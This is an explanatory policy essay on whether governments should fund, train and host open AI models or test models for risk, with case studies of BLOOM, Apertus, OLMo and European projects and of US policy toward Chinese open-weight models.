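# Should governments fund and host open AI models, or test models for risk?

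## What would a government share, and what would it test?

Developers publish open AI models for anyone to download. They keep closed models on their own or a partner's computers and let people use them only as a service. A government can help people share open models by paying for them, training them or storing them on public servers. It can also test individual models to find out whether they could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily users can get past the developer's built-in protections. Both jobs need money, computers and skilled engineers, and people disagree about whether a government that helps share models still needs to test them.

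### Weights, code and data

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, converts text into numbers and performs a long series of multiplications and additions on them to produce a probability for each word or piece of a word that could come next. The *weights* are, roughly, the numbers the model multiplies by, and a large model has many billions of them. The developer starts with random weights and has computers adjust them repeatedly until the model gets better at predicting a huge body of text. That text (or images, or sound) is the *training data*. The *source code* is the set of programs that prepare the data, train the model, test it and run the finished version.

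Someone who receives only a model's weights and the short program that runs them has a working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, explains that anyone can study, modify and pass on released weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient records in the building. A small company can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on its own documents. A malicious user can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. But the recipient of the weights can't look up what the model learned from, or how. *Open source* once meant access to the whole blueprint, while *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open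 weights as only the finished artefact.

Code alone doesn't give anyone a working model. An engineer can read how the developer filtered the data and set up the training, and can reuse the method on other data if she can pay for the computers. That would be hard for a leading model, since Bengio and colleagues put the development cost of such models at hundreds of millions of dollars. With the data alone, a researcher can check for copyrighted books, private details or missing languages, and can train another model, but she can't see how the original behaves.

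With the weights, data and code, she can connect a model's behaviour to its causes. Suppose a model scores 90 per cent on a medical exam. It may have learned medicine, or its training data may have included a website with the exam questions. With the weights alone, she can only look for indirect signs of this contamination. *Instella* (2025), which presents a family of small, fully open models, lists it among the things that are hard to audit when data are undisclosed. With the data, she can search for the questions. With the code as well, she can delete them, retrain the model and see whether the score drops. She may still not get an exact copy of the original, because, as the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges, training is hard to repeat reliably even for the original developers. But she can build a close equivalent and experiment on it as far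 as her budget allows.

For that reason, *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends that researchers choose models with published data, training code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as the most open. It also cautions that an open model lets people check a result, but somebody still has to do the checking properly. That caution applies to governments as much as to scientists.

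### From closed service to fully open model

Bengio and colleagues sort the ways of releasing a model into seven levels. The table gives an example of each, though some of these models are now old.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
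| Programming interface | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Programming interface with fine-tuning | Also adapt it, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it themselves | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code, with use restrictions | Also study and rerun the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
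| Weights, data and code, no use restrictions | All of this, for any purpose | Pythia (EleutherAI) |

The first four levels are closed models, the fifth is an open-weight model and the last two are fully open models. A ladder like this is useful, but it combines what the developer has published with what other people may do with it. *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, treats materials and permissions as separate axes and adds a third for how developers organise the work. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, go further and give each component its own scale, so a model can have open weights, secret data and partly open documentation.

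The difference matters when officials label models. On 29 May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 group of large democracies adopted a non-binding common vocabulary (Open Source Initiative, 2026). Its lowest label, "Weights Available", covers free weights under a licence that restricts their use, for instance to non-commercial purposes. "Open Weights" means the weights and the code to run them under a true open-source licence. "Open Source AI" adds the training code and normally the training data, and "Open Source AI with Open Data" requires all of the data. Read literally, this scheme would give BLOOM the lowest label because of its licence, alongside models whose makers published no data at all, even though a scientist who wants to study training data would rank BLOOM near the top.

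### What counts as open source

The best-known definition of open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. People must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it, under version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition. To make these freedoms practical, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the definition calls data information, which is enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

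Data information is the contested part, because developers can meet this requirement without sharing all their data. They must share what they legally can, say where to get public web pages or datasets on sale, and thoroughly describe data that nobody may pass on, such as patient records. Critics object that without all the data, outsiders can neither fully reproduce a model nor fully inspect it. The Initiative answers that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of medicine, and that laws that permit training on a text often forbid sharing it. Both arguments have merit, and the G7 ministers in effect kept both positions by creating two labels. A state-funded model trained on hospital records could earn the "Open Source AI" label but not the higher one.

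Most models that companies advertise as open source fail even the looser test. When volunteers tried out the Initiative's definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM and two others would probably have passed with different licences. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they had missing components, incompatible legal terms or both.

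Newer models look much the same. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 yes-or-no criteria about training. All 14 open-source releases met the criteria for access to training code and for replicable data, while none of the 27 open-weight releases met either. The researchers acknowledge that this result is partly circular, because they used code and data to sort the releases. But the gap extends beyond those two criteria, since the best-documented open-weight release met 10 of the 24 and the worst-documented open-source one met 14. Developers also don't reliably document their later models better. Meta named the sources and proportions of the data behind its first Llama model but gave no equivalent breakdown for the later versions in the sample.

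Users have moved in the same direction. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025, and by then open-weight models had overtaken open-source ones for the first time. Part of the fall probably reflects a change in the kind of model people download, since the earlier favourites were mostly small programs for classifying and searching text, and the newer ones are far larger.

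Companies limit what they share to keep a competitive edge, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *If open source is to win, it must go public* describes how unclear copyright and conflicting national laws make sharing any data risky. A government can do something about both the commercial and the legal obstacles.

### Six ways to help

A state that wants more sharing has roughly these options:

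- It can give grants to a university, a non-profit or a company that builds a model and publishes it.
- It can offer computing time on a public supercomputer.
- It can train a model itself, with its own staff or a contractor, and decide what to publish.
- It can release data that it holds or controls, such as laws, parliamentary debates, archives and public broadcasts, with a clear statement of what others may do with them.
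- It can act as a public host, storing models or datasets so that others can download or run them.
- It can attach licence conditions to public money, so that whoever takes the grant or the computing time must publish certain things on certain terms.

Grants, computing time and training by the state itself address the cost of building a model. Data releases reduce the legal risk, at least for material the state has the right to give away. Hosting does little to produce new models, and Hugging Face already stores more than two million. It also makes the state a distributor, which has to worry about which models it offers.

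Licence conditions are the cheapest of the six and the easiest to get wrong. If a ministry requires only an "open" model, the developer can release the weights under a restrictive licence and withhold everything else. The ministry will then have paid for something that companies already give away. The G7 ministers ask anyone who calls a model open to state, at a minimum, which components are available and under what restrictions, and a grant contract needs at least that much detail.

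### Testing, licensing and banning

In state evaluation, a government tests an individual model, or has others test it, to learn about its capabilities, safeguards and risks. Evaluators may measure how well the model finds flaws in software, try to talk it into answering dangerous questions, or estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. They can test the model before its public release (pre-release testing) or afterwards.

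A government's decision about what to do after testing a model is separate from the decision to test it, and people arguing about testing often go wrong by overlooking this. A licensing system forbids a developer to release a model until an authority gives permission, and a ban forbids release altogether. A government can test models without imposing either. It can pass the results to the developer, warn hospitals and power companies, or publish a report. It can even require developers to submit their models for testing and still leave the decision about release to them.

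In its *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024), the AI Policy and Governance Working Group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton distinguishes the threshold that triggers government action from the action itself, and points out that an evaluation can be either. A rule might require a test for any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The test is then the action, and the rule need not require anything further. Another rule might use a test as the threshold, applying further measures if the test shows that a model can perform some high-risk task. Only this second kind of rule can make passing a test a condition of release, and whether it does depends on the measures.

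Current American policy provides for testing models without making their release depend on the results. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release such a model to other trusted partners. This part of the order does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for publishing or distributing a model. Sceptics may object that voluntary schemes tend to become mandatory, and some people want this one to. A commentary in Tech Policy Press urges Congress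 to make risk assessment before and after release permanent and mandatory, and to explicitly include open-weight models. Such a law would amount to licensing only if Congress also made release depend on the outcome of the assessment.

### Share instead of test, or share and test?

In February 2024, NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, published a request for public comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency asked what role the government should take in setting measures of risk and in supporting or restricting the availability of weights.

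In its strong form, the proposal is that governments should share models instead of testing them, though few people defend it in quite those words. The code-hosting company GitHub comes closest in *Helping policymakers weigh the benefits of open source AI*. It argues that evaluation and regulation should focus on whole AI systems (a model together with the software around it) and how people use them, rather than on models, and that the evidence does not support government restrictions on sharing. GitHub still wants rules for high-risk systems and plans for dealing with abuse. Concluding that governments should not test models at all requires one of two further empirical claims, either of which could be false. One is that outside researchers with access to open models will find whatever a state evaluator would have found. The other is that the state's findings would make no difference once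 the weights are released.

The weak form is that governments should both share models and test them, but through separate bodies. The Working Group comes close to this. It asks for small delays and testing in proportion to the risk of a release, a strong policy bias towards making models available, and research funding for independent evaluators, but it does not ask for separate institutions to do the two jobs. As in drug regulation and auditing, the reason for separation is that an agency that has spent years and a large budget on a model will be reluctant to find that it is dangerous. Unlike the strong form, though, separation requires someone to decide which body prevails if the testing body reports a serious danger in a model that the funding body has promised to publish.

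## Why would a government pay for open models when companies already release them?

Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia already let anyone download some of their models, so taxpayers could reasonably ask what they would gain by paying for more. People who favour public funding usually give one of two answers. The first is the economic argument that markets tend to produce too little of anything people can copy freely. The second, more prominent in Washington, is that many of the best free models are Chinese. These arguments justify different kinds of spending, and a government that confuses them can easily fund the wrong projects.

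### The public-good argument

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and the supplier can't keep out people who haven't paid. Street lighting is a standard example. Published weights come close, since a million people can copy the same file and the developer can't take it back from those who paid nothing.

Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and 50,000 firms could use it. Half of them would gain $8,000 each and the other half $2,000 each, for a total of $250 million, so the model is worth training. But no firm would gain enough to train it alone. The firms could split the cost, but each would do better to let the others pay and then download the model. A developer that tried to sell the weights wouldn't recover the cost either, because the first buyer could pass a copy to the other 49,999. Unless someone has another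 reason to pay, the model won't be trained. A government could raise the $100 million by collecting $2,000 from each firm, and no firm would be worse off.

The developer can recover its costs by keeping the model closed and selling access. If it charges $2,000, every firm buys and it only breaks even. If it charges just under $8,000, half the firms buy and it takes in nearly $200 million, so it will choose the higher price. The model then exists, but 25,000 firms go without access that is worth $50 million to them together. (For now, these figures leave out the cost of running the model.) Real developers sell cheaper versions to poorer customers, which reduces this loss but doesn't eliminate it.

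American companies' use of Chinese models is a real example of developers being unable to charge for copies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where they help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash both told congressional investigators that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

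Alibaba published Qwen anyway, which the simple example can't explain. Companies often give away one product to sell another. The trade site AI News pointed out that Nvidia, IBM and Dell all sell more computing when there are more models to run. If a chip maker in the example expects the free model to bring in $120 million of extra profit on chips, it will cover the training cost itself, so the taxpayer doesn't have to. The public-good argument therefore shows only that free models depend on somebody having a side business or a sponsor that makes releasing them worthwhile. To justify public funding, supporters also need to show that companies can't be relied on to release models, or that what they release is incomplete.

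### What companies' releases leave out

Meta could stop publishing models or restrict future licences at any time, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* gives this as a main reason for public investment. Some Chinese developers have already tightened their licences to require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee.

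The risk that companies will stop releasing open models or restrict their terms is real but easy to overstate. A firm that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer changes the terms for newer versions, so it mainly loses access to the next model. One company's withdrawal would also matter little while several others still publish. But a single decision by the Chinese government could affect many developers at once, and a public team that can train models would be a kind of insurance against that. Whether the insurance is worth its price depends on how likely such a decision is and how quickly the old models go out of date.

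The gap in data and code is easier to demonstrate, as Islam and Zaman's scores showed. A chip maker's motive for giving away weights doesn't extend to data and code, because customers can buy chips and run a model without seeing its training data. The best reason to spend public money on open models is that it would pay for data and code, which companies rarely give away.

Running a model costs money even when the file is free, and a processor that is answering one person's question can't answer another's at the same moment. *If open source is to win, it must go public* therefore calls the most advanced models "impure" public goods, and compares them to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that readers must hire a guide. The comparison is apt, but it weakens the case for subsidy as much as it helps. A hosting company can charge for processor time and turn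 away people who don't pay, so an ordinary market can supply it, and several companies already do. There is still a case for helping particular people who can't afford the bill, such as university researchers. Funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for running finished models. The same paper names the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives American researchers access to open-weight models, as one of the few exceptions.

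A programme built on these claims might look like the one in *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), which the think tank Open Future published in May. The paper recommends that governments strengthen fully open models, provide public computing for them and invest in people who can build and use them. It also calls for datasets that communities govern as a shared resource, protected from companies that would take value and return nothing. It proposes one state-of-the-art "capstone" model alongside smaller specialised ones. The aim is a lasting ability to build open models, which the paper ranks above competing with commercial laboratories.

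Sieker and colleagues also offer a scale for judging how public a project is, based on whether people can access and reuse it, whether it serves a social purpose and who controls it. A company that received a grant and published weights under a restrictive licence would score poorly on the first and last criteria, even if millions of people downloaded the model. The scale is a useful check on the American proposals, most of which have a different goal.

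### The argument about China

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned in its March 2026 paper *Two Loops* that open models could give China a strategic advantage. They let Chinese companies use AI cheaply in factories, robots and laboratories. The specialised data this produces may improve later models in ways that closed American models can't easily match, even if the American models score better on tests.

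American companies are using the Chinese models too, though nobody knows how much. The three most popular models in October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. A July 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models. Neither figure measures the whole economy. OpenRouter doesn't count companies that run models on their own servers, and firms that download a model for free leave no payment to trace. The best evidence comes from the few companies that opened their records to Congress. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built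 its own-brand Composer 2 model on one from China's Moonshot AI, and the public found out only after an independent developer recognised the original.

Those records come from a seven-month investigation that ended on 20 November 2026. Two Republican committee chairmen, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee, signed the resulting report. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation was partly meant to find out whether American firms have to choose between expensive closed American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The chairmen concluded that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

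The chairmen make 12 recommendations, which ask the government both to support American open-weight models and to test Chinese ones. They want an American open-weight initiative that gives federal computing resources to the companies developing such models, and they want the president to direct agencies to use the resulting products. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several other recommendations. The government would systematically evaluate Chinese models and keep them out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. It would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from.

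They compare the situation to American telephone networks' purchases of cheap equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. The comparison holds only in part. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost at once. However, models can be harder to trace than telephone equipment, because an engineer can rename a model, modify it and build it into another product, as the Cursor case shows. A bill of materials would make models easier to trace even if nobody trained a new American one.

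Four months earlier, on 24 July 2026, a group of technology companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft had published its own appeal, a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Palantir and Meta were among the early signatories, Fortune (2026) reported. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although they sell mostly closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to a Microsoft count reported in EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). They included DoorDash, the investor Andreessen Horowitz and non-profits such as Mozilla and EleutherAI.

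Despite the long list of signatories, the requests are modest. The signatories want wider access to computing for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks, and no premature restrictions on open models. They also ask officials to distinguish theft from ordinary distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They don't ask the government to train, buy or host a model, and they don't offer to publish their own training data. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

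Anthropic, which sells closed models, didn't sign. In its own statement, it opposed a ban on open weights but asked for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model before release, along with chip export controls and action against large-scale distillation. This account comes from *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by Foundation Capital, an investment firm that takes the other side. Both camps have a commercial interest, because free models help companies that sell chips and cloud services and take customers from companies that sell access to closed models.

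Universities and non-profits, which have less to sell, ask for more openness. In September 2026 the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group headed by Carnegie Mellon, called for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" to speed up American open models, and for new partners from industry, academia and government. Its members include the open-source offices of George Washington University and Georgia Tech, according to its earlier letter to a federal research office (Open Forum for AI, 2025). The Open Source Initiative, which leads the forum's policy work, endorsed the statement in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026), arguing that open models promote competition through local control and lower costs. The passage quoted there doesn't specify an amount of money or an agency to spend it. Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, has asked more specifically for federal funding, for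 which it would presumably be a candidate, to support several types of institution that would share models, data and code.

Other appeals are mainly about leaving open models alone. In December 2026 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because industries of all kinds benefit from them, for example through lower costs (Dille, 2026). In August it had argued that restrictions would raise costs and reduce competition, and that criminals can misuse open and closed models alike (Business Software Alliance, 2026). But in July the group had also asked Congress to invest in the National AI Research Resource, which supplies researchers with computing and models, and in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's model-testing centre.

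The strategic argument is in tension with the economic one. In the worked example, a free Chinese model means that somebody in China has already paid the $100 million, while American firms get much of the benefit. On the economic argument, training a similar model would be a waste. To justify the expense, supporters of the strategic argument have to show that the free model has hidden drawbacks, such as later charges, dependence on Beijing or security flaws. If the concern is security flaws, testing the Chinese model would be far cheaper than building a rival, provided that tests can find them. Cotton's letter says that audits give only limited assurance, and the House chairmen worry that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Their case for building an American model therefore depends partly on doubts about testing.

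The strategic argument also doesn't require a fully open model. If the aim is to give Airbnb an American alternative to Qwen, weights from Meta or Nvidia are enough, even if the training data stays private. A ministry could meet the chairmen's main request by giving computing time to a large company, but that wouldn't help researchers study how the model came to behave as it does.

### The case against paying

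Sceptics can point to the open models that companies already release. Besides the Chinese models, American firms can download Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron, and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines. People also seem to prefer companies' models. In late May 2025 they were downloading one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 about six million times a month, against 900,000 for EleutherAI's Pythia and 29,000 for a version of Ai2's OLMo 2. *If open source is to win, it must go public* uses these numbers to show how heavily open AI depends on rich companies, but they are equally good evidence that a publicly funded model might find few users.

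How much it matters that a public model is weaker than private ones depends on its use. A scientist who retrains OLMo on altered data needs its openness and can accept a weaker model. A business that wants a cheap assistant has no reason to accept one, so a public model that trails private ones by a year would do little for the strategic argument. Public projects may also serve people whom companies neglect. Developers in Sweden trained GPT-SW3 because ChatGPT handled Swedish and other Nordic languages poorly. But commercial models can improve in small languages too, so a ministry should compare them with its public model again before it pays for the next version.

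Glenn Lockwood doubts that governments can keep up with AI companies. He works in AI infrastructure and used to be a contractor in government supercomputing, though he says he is no expert on policy. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024) proposed that the American government own and operate its own cloud infrastructure, data and model development. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024) objects mainly that the government would struggle to hire leading AI engineers, who want high pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports strong performers. He says it would have to pay some of them more than the president earns. He adds that most of the money would go on duplicating the industry's infrastructure, and that public computing centres can fall idle when Congress fails to pass a budget.

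These problems are serious for a state laboratory that tries to match OpenAI, but less so for a grant programme. Lockwood himself praises the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation for building national supercomputers through contractors, and Sieker and colleagues also advise against trying to own every layer. A university team that gets computing time on such a machine avoids most of the hiring problem, although it still has to keep its best students. A budget crisis would interrupt a public service that runs models for people, but copies of published weights would keep working on other people's computers. Lockwood doesn't extend the staffing objection to agencies that test models, but it applies to them too, because they have to recruit from the same small pool of engineers.

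Lockwood also argues that governments have innovated mainly where there was no commercial interest, as with the moon landings, whereas AI makes money. *If open source is to win, it must go public* cites GPS, the internet and the Hubble telescope against the general charge that the public sector is inefficient, but these examples don't answer his argument, because none of them had to compete with a large private industry from the start. A better answer is that companies make money from AI largely by selling access, chips and other products, and hardly anyone makes money by publishing training data. So his objection, though strong against a government chatbot, is weak against a fully open model for research.

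Lockwood also disputes the Vanderbilt paper's safety argument that the government needs its own models so that public employees and independent researchers can test advanced AI. He replies that the most capable models will be proprietary anyway, so officials would learn more by working with the companies that make them. If he is right, testing is a poor reason to build public models, though researchers may still need fully open ones to find out why a model behaves as it does.

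A government might instead order companies to disclose more. That would cost taxpayers less than training a model, but it can't make companies publish data they have no right to share, and it doesn't provide the computers needed to run the models.

The last worry is that public money will go to the companies whose power it is meant to reduce. Training needs chips and data centres, and a handful of firms supply most of them. *If open source is to win, it must go public* acknowledges that Meta and other companies that build on open models would gain if the state paid to run them. A government can buy from Nvidia without wasting money, just as a hospital can buy scanners from a large manufacturer. But it wastes money when it pays for a release that would have happened anyway. In the worked example, a chip maker that expects $120 million in extra profit would accept a $100 million grant and then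 publish the same weights it had already planned to release. A ministry can guard against this by paying only for what the company wouldn't otherwise give away, such as the data, the training code or computing time for researchers who couldn't afford it.

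## What have publicly funded open models and repositories delivered?

Governments in Europe, the United States and India have already paid for open models, or for repositories where researchers can find them. The models have usually come with the data and code that companies leave out, but they have trailed the best company models of their time. There is much better evidence about what the projects released than about who uses it.

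### BLOOM, a model from a single grant

BigScience, a temporary research project coordinated by Hugging Face, made the first large attempt at a publicly funded open model. In 2022 it trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, with computing time worth about €3 million from French research agencies. More than 1,000 people from 66 countries and 250 organisations took part, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), a study of 14 language-model projects. The computing centre had invited BigScience to use the machine. Centres also benefit from huge training runs, which are a good stress test for new hardware.

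BLOOM has 176 billion weights and covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience published the weights, the code and much of the training data, though some of the data was available only to people who accepted conditions. The licence forbids a list of harmful uses, which prevents BLOOM from being called open source. On English tests, BLOOM generally scored below OPT, a model of about the same size that Meta had released two months earlier. One likely reason is that only about a third of BLOOM's training text was in English.

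BigScience then wound down and users moved on. Linåker and colleagues cite research that describes developers on Hugging Face as nomads, who gather around a new model and soon leave for a newer one. But later projects often inherit the tools and experience of earlier ones. A ministry that pays for a single training run should expect the model to be used only briefly, and the data, code and trained engineers to be useful for longer.

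### What Switzerland paid for

Switzerland has kept a team in place to update its model. In September 2025 two federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, released Apertus together with CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. CSCS contributed more than 10 million hours of processor time on its Alps supercomputer, and the board that oversees the two universities also provided funding, according to EPFL's *Apertus*. The telecoms company Swisscom also contributed. EPFL does not give a price for the processor time, but at a rental price of $2 an hour it would be worth about $20 million, not counting salaries. The same allocation also supported research on other, specialised models, so Apertus itself used only part of it.

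The team published two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. *Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), says the team also released checkpoints, the training code, the test suites and the scripts that rebuild the training data. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the models commercially. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the text in languages other than English. The team describes the larger version as the first fully open model at that scale.

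The current version, Apertus 1.5, came out on 24 July 2026. It accepts images as well as text and has experimental support for speech. The team trained the existing models further, the small one on another 4 trillion tokens and the large one on another 2 trillion, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Updating a public model this way costs less than building a new one each year. The team has also released 16 smaller models for people with less powerful computers (CSCS, 2026).

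Apertus still depends on companies, however. Its training code builds on Nvidia's. To teach the model which answers to prefer on ordinary topics, the team used a scoring model that another developer had built on Meta's Llama. For political and moral topics, the team wrote a charter of 11 principles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and federalism, and had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B grade sample answers against it. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, agreement with the principles averaged 97 per cent, excluding neutral answers, although few people would object to principles like "Preventing Harm". If companies stopped publishing weights, a public project like this one would lose some of its tools. That strengthens the case for public funding as insurance, but it also makes the insurance incomplete.

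### Copyright and personal data

The most useful thing about Apertus for other governments may be how its team handled the legal risks of training data. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages not to copy. Developers who respect these files usually follow the version in place when someone copied the page, so a newspaper that blocked AI companies in 2024 could still find its articles from 2016 in a training set.

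Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied websites' robots.txt files from January 2025 to older copies of the sites. They checked the million English sites that had contributed the most text, and the top million in other languages. If a site's file barred AI crawlers from some content, they deleted that content from every copy made between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the others. A government can require this level of filtering and still keep most of its data.

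The method still assumes consent unless a website refuses, so when the team found no robots.txt file, it treated the text as usable. If a stranger posts a novel on someone else's website, the novelist can't edit that site's file to refuse. The team designed the rules to satisfy the data provisions of the EU's AI Act and similar laws, but a court might not agree that they do.

Its treatment of personal data was more basic. A program searched for email addresses, internet addresses and international bank account numbers, and replaced each with a marker. This kind of pattern search can't recognise a sentence that gives somebody's name and illness. The team did not run the search on mathematical text or computer code, because it produced too many false alarms there.

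To make the model less likely to recite its training text, the team used a method called Goldfish loss. Developers normally correct a model on every token it predicts. Here, the training program skipped about 2 per cent of the tokens, so the model was never trained on the whole of a passage. To test the method, the team planted extracts from out-of-copyright books in the training data, some once and others up to 128 times. It then gave the model the start of each extract and compared the model's continuation with the original. On average, the overlap was no greater for extracts that appeared 128 times in the training data than for those that never appeared.

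The model still closely reproduced 22 of the 10,672 planted extracts, all from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems, the Bible and the US Constitution. The training program decides which tokens to skip by looking at the 50 tokens before them. If two websites print the same poem with different line breaks, the program skips different words in each copy, and the model can learn the complete poem from the two together. The protection is therefore weakest for the texts that people copy most often. Popular song lyrics that are under copyright and appear on hundreds of websites would presumably be at risk for the same reason.

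### OLMo and the European models

In the United States, a private non-profit built the best-known fully open models before large-scale federal funding arrived. Ai2, set up by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, released its first OLMo model in February 2024. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a five-year project, led by Ai2, to build open models for science. The NSF committed $75 million, and Nvidia committed another $77 million in equipment and software.

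The two OLMo 2 models that researchers often use for comparison came out in November 2024 and March 2025, before the grant, so they can't be counted among its results. Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025, three months after the grant, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Three months is too short to plan and train such a model from the beginning, so much of the work must have started before the grant. Ai2 published Olmo 3's weights, intermediate checkpoints, code and training data, and put the models under the Apache 2.0 licence. Ai2 says the larger reasoning version came close to Qwen3-32B after training on about a sixth as much text.

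The European Union funds a larger consortium, OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 with 20 universities, companies and computing centres. It aims to produce open models for all the EU's official languages and several others. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, and the partners also apply for time on Europe's public supercomputers. The early releases were small reference models, which help researchers compare training data but aren't meant to serve the public as assistants. The project runs until early 2028, so it is too soon to judge the main models.

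People easily confuse OpenEuroLLM with EuroLLM, an earlier project that also had EU support and has already released models with 1.7 billion and 9 billion weights. EuroLLM's results are some evidence of what European public money can produce, but they aren't OpenEuroLLM's.

### How good are the models?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the same tests on Apertus, other fully open models and several companies' open-weight models. The table below gives average scores for two groups of tests. The first covers reasoning, mathematics and science questions that the team never used to adjust Apertus. The second covers knowledge of different countries and cultures.

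| Model (weights, in billions) | Main backer | Reasoning and science | Cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (70) | Swiss public bodies | 51.4 | 61.5 |
| Apertus (8) | Swiss public bodies | 45.1 | 58.6 |
| OLMo 2 (32) | Ai2 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| EuroLLM preview (22) | EU-supported consortium | 50.2 | 57.0 |
| Teuken (7) | German research consortium | 36.4 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | Meta | 65.8 | 69.6 |
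| Qwen2.5 (72) | Alibaba | 64.9 | 66.8 |

Apertus trailed the same-sized Llama 3.3 by about 14 points on reasoning and science and by 8 on cultural knowledge. OLMo 2, which is also open, beat Apertus on reasoning and science with fewer than half as many weights, so openness alone doesn't explain the gap. Apertus did better than OLMo 2 on cultural knowledge, and it translated between German and Romansh, Switzerland's smallest official language, better than Llama did. The Swiss team had aimed for wide language coverage, accepting some loss in other abilities, and roughly achieved that.

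The comparison may slightly overstate how well the companies' models perform, because outsiders can't check whether Meta's or Alibaba's training data included the test questions. But independent testers reached a similar verdict about the first Apertus. heise online's *Apertus tested* found that it was one of the few models with truly complete documentation, but that it couldn't compete with the state of the art. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, reports that an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at its release.

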